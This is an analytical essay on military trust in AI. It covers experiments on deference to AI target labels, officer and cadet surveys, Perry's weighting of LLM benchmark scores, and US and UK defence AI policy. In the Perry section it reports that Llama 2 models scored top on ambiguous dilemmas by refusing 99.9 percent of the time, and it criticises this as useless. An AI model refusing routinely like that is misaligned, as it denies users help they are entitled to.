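Suppose 100 unarmed people approach a checkpoint, and a gunner working alone would shoot 42 of them, the rate at which the trainees seem to have erred in clear footage. If she is given AI labels and ignores them, she still shoots 42, however accurate they are. If she always follows them, she shoots 10 people when the labels are right 90 percent of the time and 50 when they are right half the time. Neither ignoring the labels nor always following them is safe unless someone knows how the system's accuracy compares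 with the gunner's.

This also weakens a common moral ground for accepting decision support, that a human makes the decision. The trainees did make their own decisions, and shot many unarmed people. The American participants also formally made the final decision, but when the robot's identification differed from theirs, they usually adopted it. An officer's approval protects civilians only if the officer has some way to tell when the machine is right. Holbrook's team suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing it only when the person asks for it. Both might reduce deference, but they wouldn't help people who already ignore the system and could make them neglect it more.

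Moral concern may have independently influenced reliance. In both American experiments, participants who had first identified allies were less likely to change their answer than those who had first identified enemies. The robot's advice was random in both cases, so its accuracy does not explain the difference. Holbrook's team think that people were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. Participants might also have been surer of their memory after seeing the symbol for allies, which the analysis of changed answers did not take into account. If the researchers are right, people need more persuading to attack than to hold back. This would give civilians some protection from a machine that wrongly identifies them as enemies, but not if the person had already made the same mistake.

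## Officers in Finland, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands on acceptable uses of AI

In 2023 and 2025, Finnish officers on the General Staff Officer Course answered survey questions about whether AI should be used for military tasks. Turunen and Keinonen (2026), in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, report that the officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks, provided that people stayed involved in the decisions. Earlier surveys had found Australian cadets and Dutch defence staff similarly wary of weapons that use force on their own.

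### Six statements for Finnish officers

The 134 officers came from every branch of the Finnish Defence Forces and from the Border Guard, and they made up 69 percent of those invited. They rated six statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 5 (fully agree), and about 68 percent of them also explained their answers in writing. Three of the statements concerned AI:

- AI could run narrowly defined operations by itself, including giving orders to soldiers.
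- AI should do only routine data collection and monitoring.
- The officer could rely directly on an AI system's common operational picture, which is the shared view of where forces are and what is happening.

The other questions were whether armed forces should refrain from cyber operations when they do not know the exact consequences, whether cyber and electronic warfare had changed the character of war, and whether a war fought only in cyberspace was possible soon. None of the six questions was about the use of AI in cyber warfare. An officer who accepted both AI in planning and risky cyber operations might still object to software that chose which network to attack.

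The word "could" makes the statement about orders hard to interpret. An officer might agree that AI is capable of giving orders and still think it shouldn't. An officer who disagreed might think the software isn't good enough, or that no machine should have this authority however good it is. The written explanations are therefore more useful than the ratings for distinguishing moral grounds from instrumental ones.

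The questions also assumed that there were no legal barriers and that other NATO members had approved something similar. Assuming legality removed one moral objection, and allied approval may have eased others, especially in a country that had only recently joined the alliance.

### Ethics and military effect in the Finnish answers

Many officers wrote that AI should not make decisions that affect human lives, involve lethal force or carry legal liability. Several added that a human must always bear responsibility for lethal force, on ethical grounds and under criminal law. This is a moral objection to using AI for such decisions, so making the AI more accurate would not resolve it.

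Some officers allowed exceptions. One suggestion was that AI could issue an order as well as a human when there was practically no alternative to the action, since there would be hardly any judgement to hand over. Another was that AI could give orders to autonomous systems but not to people. This fits Sparrow and Henschke's unease about machines commanding soldiers, but it would let an AI order an armed drone to attack. Officers who wanted a human behind every use of lethal force would presumably reject that.

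The officers' military reasons mostly favoured AI. They thought it could model options and risks, draw up command structures and help with planning, and they valued its speed and efficiency. Some expected it to combine vast amounts of data into an operational picture with fewer mistakes than a single human would make. Many would trust that picture only if the system had been tested enough, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand, while others were not yet ready to trust it. The conditions for trust are largely instrumental, although an officer who must answer for a strike also has a moral reason to want to understand the picture behind it.

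Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers as wanting a human supervisor "on the loop", but many of the written answers left the final decision to humans, which is closer to approval "in the loop". The difference matters greatly for a weapon that fires within seconds. Turunen and Keinonen weaken the requirement further when they argue that a commander who chooses to use an AI-operated weapon has already made the human decision. Almost any autonomous weapon would meet that standard, because someone launches it.

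The officers reasoned about cyber operations much as they would about artillery. They pointed out that nobody knows all the consequences of any attack beforehand, and some thought the usual identification of targets and estimates of collateral damage were enough. On moral grounds, cyber operations seemed a less violent option to try before physical force, but officers still wanted the effects on bystanders, society and infrastructure assessed. They would accept more risk if Finland's existence were at stake and be more cautious when attacking. National survival is a military aim, but a soldier may also feel morally bound to protect it, so this answer is not clearly moral or instrumental.

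### The change by autumn 2025

By autumn 2025, most responses to the statement about routine tasks favoured using AI as widely as possible, a change between the surveys that Turunen and Keinonen single out. Officers wrote that restrictions would only give an adversary the advantage, and that other countries would develop military AI anyway. Across the whole survey, a key argument for accepting AI and cyber capabilities was the need to keep up with technology and with adversaries, above all Russia.

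Turunen and Keinonen call the change significant but describe no test of whether it could be due to chance. The surveys also probably reached different classes of students, so individual officers may not have changed their minds. Two more years of war in Ukraine and rapid progress in AI could both have influenced the later answers, and the surveys cannot separate their effects.

Even if attitudes did change, the officers' moral limits may not have, since someone can reject the rule that AI should do only routine work and still insist that a person decides whom to kill. Turunen and Keinonen report no similar change in the answers about giving orders. Yet they conclude that "a small nation cannot afford moral superiority" over its adversary, a judgement of their own that goes further than the officers' answers. Many of the officers who wanted wider use of AI also wanted humans to keep responsibility,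 and apparently saw no need to choose between the two.

The officers' explanations resemble those of the Americans in Lushenko's surveys, who preferred some human control and worried about falling behind rivals. Turunen and Keinonen note the resemblance but warn that the questions and groups were too different to compare directly. The surveys therefore don't show whether Finns are more or less willing than Americans to accept military AI.

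### A British study of a different technology

Lushenko argues that officers judge AI by similar considerations at every level of war. He relies partly on *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere* (Miron, Sattler and colleagues, 2025), which reports research among senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College. The research was about human augmentation, the use of science or technology to take a person's physical or psychological performance beyond its normal limits, but Lushenko describes it as a study of the officers' attitudes to AI.

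Miron and colleagues held nine focus groups and surveyed 43 serving military personnel online. Participants judged how important and appropriate nine ethical principles were for developing, adopting and using augmentation, and gave their reasons. The principles require augmentation to be necessary, to comply with international law and to respect dignity, privacy, equity and informed consent. They also require transparency and accountability, continuing review and attention to the wider effects on society. The researchers had proposed the principles in earlier work and suggested several refinements after hearing from the participants.

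Most of these principles are moral. Necessity comes closest to an instrumental ground, because a technology that adds nothing to a mission can hardly be necessary for it. Accountability and international law also apply to AI, and officers who care about them when soldiers receive implants probably care about them when software proposes targets. Informed consent is much harder to apply to AI, because it protects the soldier whose body the technology changes, while the people most at risk from a targeting system are on the other side and have no chance to consent.

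The study therefore does not directly support Lushenko's claim about how officers judge AI at different levels of war. It also does not establish which uses of AI British officers would accept.

### Australian cadets in 2019

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report a survey of more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were between 18 and 24, and they answered in early 2019, before generative AI became widely available. A later group of trainees at the academy ignored AI labels in simulated shooting decisions.

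Cadets said how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots. Deploying beside an armed robot exposes a soldier to its mistakes, so this question measures trust, in the sense of willingness to be vulnerable, more closely than a question about approval of the technology would.

| What the robot does | Unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy |
|---|---|
| Nothing without a human operator, who controls every function | 3.3% |
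| Some preprogrammed functions by itself, under human control | 6.0% |
| Preprogrammed decisions to use force in predefined areas | About 32% |
| Uses force independently, as an autonomous weapon | About 47% |

The lower two percentages are estimates from the published figures. For preprogrammed decisions to use force, 51.7 percent of cadets were at least somewhat willing and about 16.6 percent were unsure, which leaves about 32 percent. For the autonomous weapon, the estimate weights the results for the army, air force and navy by each service's share of the sample:

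0.45 × 48.2 + 0.33 × 50.0 + 0.22 × 41.9 ≈ 47.4

Opposition to deploying with a fully autonomous weapon did not exceed 50 percent in any of the services, which contradicts Galliott and Wyatt's conclusion that a significant majority of cadets would be unwilling to do so. Fewer than half may have been willing, because some cadets were unsure rather than unwilling. The clearer result is that unwillingness rose from 6 to about 32 percent when the robot began to make decisions about force.

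The wording of the questions also seems to have affected the answers. Galliott and Wyatt point out that the two least autonomous descriptions could fit equipment Australia already used, such as remotely operated gun turrets. The few cadets who rejected those robots would probably have agreed to travel in a vehicle with such a turret, so the word "robot" may have put them off.

Cadets also rated how much 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks influenced their views. Between 83 and 89 percent considered it important that autonomous systems might reduce harm to civilians, Australian forces or allied personnel. Fewer than 12 percent considered reducing harm to enemy combatants as important. Accuracy in targeting and identification was important to more than 86 percent, and safety to 83 percent. Only 26.5 percent considered lower costs important, although they are a common argument for autonomous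 systems.

Protecting lives and targeting accurately are both moral and instrumental grounds, as they were in Lushenko's experiment, so the ratings cannot show how much of the cadets' concern was moral. The low rating for harm to the enemy suggests that their concern for human life depended heavily on whose life it was. Galliott and Wyatt see this low rating as a warning sign and recommend more ethics training.

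The Australian cadets distinguished more sharply between control and accountability. Loss of human control was an important risk to 75.5 percent of them, and accountability problems were to 59.4 percent. If they had wanted control only so that somebody could answer for the machine's actions, the two figures should have been closer. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that more cadets feared a machine going rogue than worried about military accountability. People can thus demand human control partly for an instrumental reason, the fear that a machine will not do what its users want. The Finnish officers emphasized responsibility much more in their explanations, but they were writing freely about AI giving orders, while the cadets were rating a list of risks.

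The ratings are also weak evidence because Galliott and Wyatt asked cadets to report what influenced them, which people do not always know. Lushenko's experiment measured the influence instead. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (2021), also by Galliott and Wyatt, and *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 chapter by Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, appear to draw on the same survey of cadets and should not count as independent support.

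### Dutch defence staff and the claim of uncritical deference

Ilse Verdiesen completed a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology in 2017 with the support of the Dutch army. In her final experiment, 239 military and civilian staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence each read about one of three weapons (Verdiesen, 2017, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*). The weapon was either a drone with a human operator, an autonomous weapon whose description mentioned no mental abilities, or an autonomous weapon that could plan and set its own goals. All three weapons did the same thing with the same result.

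Verdiesen tested whether military personnel attribute mental states to autonomous weapons by asking about thought, free will, setting goals and achieving them. Respondents attributed more of these qualities to the plainly described autonomous weapon than to the human-operated drone, so she rejected her hypothesis that military personnel see autonomous weapons as tools without mental states, like any other weapon.

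They also had more trust and confidence in the human-operated drone's actions and supported them more. They thought it showed more respect for human dignity, and it made them less anxious. But they considered the actions of the human-operated and autonomous weapons equally fair, and had similar expectations of how each would act in future.

Because the outcomes were identical, respondents could not fault the autonomous weapons for more civilian deaths or missed targets. They might still have had an instrumental reason for distrust if they expected those weapons to fail later, but their similar expectations count against this. The lower rating for human dignity suggests that many objected to letting a machine carry out the attack. This is some of the better evidence that a moral ground can affect trust when performance stays the same. It is still limited, because a sample this small could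 have missed a real difference in expectations, and because Verdiesen's exploration of these attitudes was descriptive.

She also warns that the group given the plain description of the autonomous weapon had 32 more respondents than the group given the human-operated drone. Some people may have signed up for a survey on autonomous weapons and left when they read about an ordinary drone, in which case the groups were no longer fully comparable. A software fault could also explain the difference.

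Lushenko cites this thesis for the claim that service members uncritically defer to machines when making decisions. Verdiesen's summary of her findings contains no such claim. Her experiment could not have measured deference, because participants neither received advice from a machine nor had a decision to hand over to one. Its main result on trust suggests the opposite, since respondents trusted the weapon more when it had a human operator. Lushenko also says that research finding such deference often relies on qualitative methods and unfalsifiable claims. Verdiesen's thesis did include six interviews with experts, but its central test was a randomised experiment that refuted her hypothesis.

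### Where the public draws the line

Members of the public also distinguish between AI that informs a human decision and AI that kills without one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses, such as recommending safe evacuation routes, did not involve lethal force. The other three were identifying possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

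In every country, civilians on average rated non-lethal uses higher than lethal ones, and they rated the system that destroyed enemy units by itself lowest. Support fell as AI took over more of the decision, and the final step to full autonomy reduced it more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. Even so, the average rating for the fully autonomous lethal system was below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89.

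Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy, with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together. It predicted lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system about eight times as strongly as it did for the six uses together. Even for that system, a general belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor as moral opposition, and it predicted higher support. Many people seem to judge most military AI by their general view of AI, and to apply a moral rule about machines mainly when a machine would kill by itself.

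The Finnish officers and Australian cadets became warier at a similar point, but without a common scale we cannot tell which group was warier. The six uses also differed in purpose, not only in lethality and delegation, and helping people evacuate is appealing whether a human or a machine makes the decision. The system that killed by itself was defensive, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an autonomous weapon sent to attack would provoke stronger moral opposition.

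## How armed forces weigh ethics against performance in policy and assessment

An armed force choosing between AI systems must decide how much a moral weakness should count against good performance. *Trust but Verify* (Perry 2026), by Colonel Michael Perry of the US Air Force, quantifies this judgement for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It proposes that commanders assess these models on character, competence and control, much as they assess a lieutenant. Air University Press accepted the paper, which shares its main title with Roff and Danks's, in May 2025 and published it in March 2026.

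### Scores for character, competence and control

Competence covers truthfulness, robustness and privacy, so it is mostly an instrumental ground for trust. Character covers ethics, fairness and safety, which are mostly moral grounds, although Perry admits that a model has no character in the ordinary sense. Control concerns whether, in practice, people can understand the model's advice and trace who is responsible when it goes wrong.

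| Pillar | What the tests cover | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge from memory; spotting false claims in a question | 1.5 |
| | Checking facts against evidence; avoiding invented facts; coping with unfamiliar input | 1.4 |
| | Coping with messy input | 1.3 |
| | Resisting the urge to tell users what they want to hear | 1.1 |
| | Privacy | 0.8 |
| Character | Judging whether actions are wrong | 1.4 |
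| | Clear moral dilemmas | 1.3 |
| | Social norms; stereotypes; disparagement; resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | 1.2 |
| | Ambiguous dilemmas; neutrality; refusing misuse; answering harmless requests | 1.1 |
| | Emotional awareness; avoiding toxic language | 1.0 |
| Control | Transparency; accountability | 1.3 |

Perry set the weights by his own judgement and defends them with military examples. He puts factual accuracy first partly because poor intelligence about weapons of mass destruction shaped the Iraq war. He puts privacy last because secure networks already protect military data. He also limits the role of safety, since a bomb-disposal team has good reason to ask questions about explosives that a civilian chatbot might refuse to answer.

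Perry took his results from *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) rather than testing models himself. *TrustLLM* ran 16 models through more than 30 datasets and published each model's rank on a test if it came in the top eight. Those results were over two years old when Perry's paper appeared, and they describe models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 that newer ones have long since replaced. Control has weights but no scores, because nobody had a usable test of transparency or accountability. Perry recommends that people judge control through simulations, interviews and attempts to make the model fail.

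The moral tests also fit military decisions poorly. Perry gives the highest moral weight to the ETHICS dataset, because a model that advises on strikes must grasp principles such as proportionality. But models tested on it only label general moral scenarios "wrong" or "not wrong", and Perry acknowledges that the dataset does not closely match the principles guiding US military conduct. According to the project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, a model scores well on ambiguous dilemmas by refusing to answer. The Llama 2 models tied for first place by refusing 99.9 percent of the time, which would not help a commander facing a hard choice.

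### Changing the weights

Perry calls his assessment weighted, but he did not multiply the scores by the weights, because the tests' scales differ too much. He compared the models by eye, giving the most attention to the most heavily weighted tests. He concluded that the OpenAI and Meta models were the strongest candidates but did not give a numbered ranking.

Ranks make a rough version of the missing sum possible. Suppose each model earns

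points = (9 − rank) × weight

on every test, and nothing if it ranks below eighth. GPT-4's first place for spotting false claims is then worth 8 × 1.5 = 12 points. Applying this to the ranks that Sun and colleagues published gives the following totals for the five leading models.

| Model | Competence | Character | Perry's weights | Competence doubled | Character doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
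| GPT-4 | 101.8 | 92.9 | 194.7 | 296.5 | 287.6 |
| Llama2-70b | 81.5 | 68.6 | 150.1 | 231.6 | 218.7 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2 | 65.3 | 149.5 | 233.7 | 214.8 |
| Llama2-13b | 64.9 | 58.1 | 123.0 | 187.9 | 181.1 |
| ERNIE | 48.1 | 66.1 | 114.2 | 162.3 | 180.3 |

GPT-4 leads on both competence and character, so it ranks first however the two pillars are weighted. ChatGPT ranks second when competence counts double, and Llama2-70b ranks second when character does. The difference between them is tiny under Perry's own weights and depends on how repeated tests are counted. Perry wanted privacy to matter least, but its six tests, weighted 0.8 each, together count for more than any single test of truthfulness. If the repeated tests are averaged first, ChatGPT ranks second even when character counts double.

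The weights matter so little partly because the same models tend to do well on both pillars. Sun and colleagues found that trustworthiness and usefulness usually rise together, perhaps because answering a moral question well requires understanding it. This table would therefore be of little help to an army that had to choose between a capable model and an ethical one.

Perry also makes a mistake in his written verdict that matters more than the weights. He calls GPT-4 comparatively weak in explicit ethics and external knowledge, but Sun and colleagues ranked it first on both. His table appears to leave some of those first-place ranks blank. A blank normally means a rank below eighth, so he may have misread them as low ranks.

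### Failings that no score can offset

ERNIE ranks third on character, ahead of ChatGPT. But Baidu, a Chinese company, makes it, so an American commander would presumably refuse to plan a war with it whatever its score. A weighted sum cannot represent facts like this, which rule a system out.

The same problem arises with moral failings. In the sum above, a model that drops from first place to below eighth on the ETHICS test loses 11.2 points, but it can gain 12 by rising from below eighth to first on spotting false claims. Yet Perry writes that a model unable to reason about proportionality poses an unacceptable risk, and that "some flaws are simply unacceptable." He is just as strict about competence, and would bar from use any model that cannot reliably get its facts right. These are minimum standards, and a summed score does not enforce them.

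An army could instead discard every model that fails a minimum standard and rank the rest, and a few such standards would change the outcome far more than doubling a weight does. If it required models to place in the top eight on each of moral verdicts, social norms, clear dilemmas and emotional awareness, Llama2-70b would be eliminated for its moral verdicts, while Mistral-7b, with about half as many points overall, would remain. Adding the same requirement for ambiguous dilemmas would eliminate all 16 models.

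Ranks are a bad basis for such standards, however, because they show only how models compare with each other. Most of the models answered clear moral questions correctly less than 70 percent of the time, so a model could rank fairly high on that test and still be unfit to advise on a strike.

A strict minimum might also exclude a model that would save lives in a narrow role with a competent officer checking its work. Perry thinks weak moral judgement may matter less in planning an evacuation, where the rules are clear, than in a situation without clear rules. The minimum should therefore be set separately for each use. A model that cannot reason about proportionality may still summarise supply reports, but it should not recommend targets, however factually accurate it is.

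Even a model that passed every test could do moral harm by changing the people who use it. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's staff school, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI may lose practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to judge what is right in a particular situation. They expect this "moral deskilling" even where AI makes decisions more accurate, because people learn to judge through practice. Their main case is Israel's use of AI in Gaza to select targets faster, but they do not claim to show that the officers involved lost any skill. Because benchmarks of the model alone could not detect such a loss, researchers would have to measure officers' unaided judgement before and after months of working with such a system.

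### American policy before and after January 2026

American policy used to combine moral and instrumental grounds for trusting AI. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted the principles that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliability is mainly an instrumental ground, and equity is mainly a moral one. Traceability is both, because a record of how a system reached its output helps engineers fix faults and investigators decide who was responsible.

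The department's 2022 strategy, which Troath quotes in *Trusting technology to wage war*, called responsible AI "a journey to trust". The department expected ethical use, as well as safe systems, to produce "appropriate levels of trust", which is close to calibrated trust. It expected that trust to speed up adoption and sharpen its competitive edge. Moral grounds thus helped to justify trust, but the reason for wanting trust was largely instrumental. A year earlier, the navy had gone further, calling it a myth that ethics gets in the way of effectiveness and describing ethics as a source of advantage for the United States and its allies.

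Arguing that ethics brings military advantage is a convenient way to defend it inside an organisation that exists to win wars, but the argument is fragile. If leaders come to believe that ethical requirements slow them down, the same argument gives them a reason to drop those requirements.

In January 2026 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, issued a new AI strategy. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, dates it to 9 January. One section of the strategy, titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", aims to clarify what "responsible AI" means. Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy forbids the department to use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. It also orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for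 AI services.

The ban on tuning has a political aim but is justified partly on grounds of accuracy. Perry supports the opposite practice, testing for stereotypes, partly for a similar reason, which is to prevent hidden biases from distorting a commander's judgement. Both may be right about particular models, because a model can give false answers if its training data contained a stereotype or if its developers overcorrected for one. Only tests of the model's answers can show the cause.

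The contract language concerns who may set moral limits. A supplier that agreed to "any lawful use" could hardly forbid a use the law allows, so the law would become the main external limit on what the department does with the system. The law does set a minimum standard, but some of the officers surveyed wanted more than legality. Many of the Finns objected to machines making lethal decisions even assuming those decisions were legal, and Lushenko's officers preferred international regulation to none.

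The emphasis in U.S. military AI policy has moved towards instrumental grounds. The stated aim of the War Department's AI strategy is to make American forces "more lethal and efficient", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* describes plans to use AI agents for decision support from campaign planning to the attack itself. The U.S. Navy likewise promised "warfighting advantage" and faster, better decisions when it announced its own data and AI strategy.

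The status of the five principles is less clear. Redefining "responsible AI" does not in itself withdraw them, and the Department of the Air Force lists the earlier responsible AI strategy on its website. But the listing is undated and may be older than the new strategy, and a document can stay on a website after people stop applying it. The principles may still be formally in force, but it would be unwise to assume in late 2026 that they guide what the department buys or how it fights.

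### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

Britain has kept the language of ethics and built an administrative system around it. The Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles in 2022 and later expanded on them in JSP 936. Then 17 organisations, including the army and the agency that buys submarines, each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. These officers make sure that someone competent tests or certifies systems, but don't do it themselves. Each year they submit a statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

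The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the first statements, justifies checking systems on both moral and instrumental grounds. The ministry warns that without enough assurance, forces may use a system before it is safe, or wait too long and miss an opportunity. It wants to use AI where this brings clear benefits "or more ethical outcomes". Staff use a toolkit to identify ethical risks, then weigh them against the benefits they seek.

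Balancing alone would have the same weakness as Perry's weights, since a large enough benefit could outweigh any moral risk. To limit this, Britain's defence ministry treats legal obligations as binding and may send novel, risky or contentious uses to very senior officials or ministers. Staff handle other risks at the lowest suitable level, so referral depends largely on whether a junior team recognises that its project is contentious. A targeting system would obviously be contentious, but a tool that only sorts intelligence reports might not seem so, even if another unit later uses the results to choose targets.

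The ministry describes its implementation as "at a formative stage". All the statements identified a shortage of qualified people as a problem, although over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training in AI ethics. The report relies on the organisations' own accounts and gives no example of an ethical review stopping a system. Balis and O'Neill argued that commanders need to trust the organisation around an AI system. Britain now has more of that kind of organisation in place, but officers would have better reason to trust it if they had seen it reject a system.

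### Trusted against whom and for what

Troath examined British, American and Australian defence documents that discuss trust and ethics in robotics and AI, and she thinks their language is part of the problem. Building on Maja Zehfuss's claim that talk of ethics has helped to legitimise war, she argues that talk of trust now has a similar effect. Once a government promises trustworthy weapons, debate turns to how engineers can build them, and the government has less need to explain whom it will use them against and for what purpose.

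Some of her best evidence comes from a British strategy from 2022, which describes the immediate challenge as making sure that ethical issues and questions of trust "do not impede" the responsible development of AI. This wording assumes that development will go ahead and be responsible, and it treats ethics as a possible source of delay. The Australian navy similarly states that it "will develop trusted autonomous capabilities", which treats trust as a feature it can order. Several documents also assume that one's own side will behave ethically and the enemy will not.

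This leaves out the purpose for which a system is used. Suppose a targeting aid passes every British test, and two governments buy it. One uses it to repel an invasion and the other to hold territory it has seized. In both cases the software is equally accurate, officers approve each strike, the records are in order, and the score under Perry's scheme is the same. Yet someone who thinks the occupation unjust has a strong moral reason to oppose the second use, and no test of the system would reveal that reason.

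The most persuasive reply is that in a democracy, the decision about whom to fight belongs with ministers and parliaments, not in documents about building and checking AI. Whichever way they decide, they need assurance that the equipment works and can be used lawfully. The British arrangements also leave some room for Troath's questions. The ministry calls its understanding of harms, including those to civilians, a foundation of its policy. It requires each team to apply the principles to its own use of AI, sends contentious uses to ministers, and has an ethics panel that includes critics from outside the armed forces.

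This answers part of the criticism. Troath chose documents that use the language of trust, so she cannot show from them that governments ignore the purpose of a war elsewhere. She also acknowledges that she has not shown any effect on decisions or practice. But the ministry says its 2025 report "does not address wider impacts of AI adoption", which is close to what she alleges. Sign-off by ministers helps only if they consider why AI is being used as well as the risks, and they belong to the government that wants the advantage.

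The American strategy of January 2026 happens to test her argument. If ethical language hides the politics of war, dropping much of it, as the strategy does, should make the politics visible. The new strategy states its aim of lethality more openly, but it still justifies AI as a race against unnamed adversaries. A government can evidently avoid saying whom its weapons are for without calling them ethical, so the language of trust is at most one way to avoid saying it.
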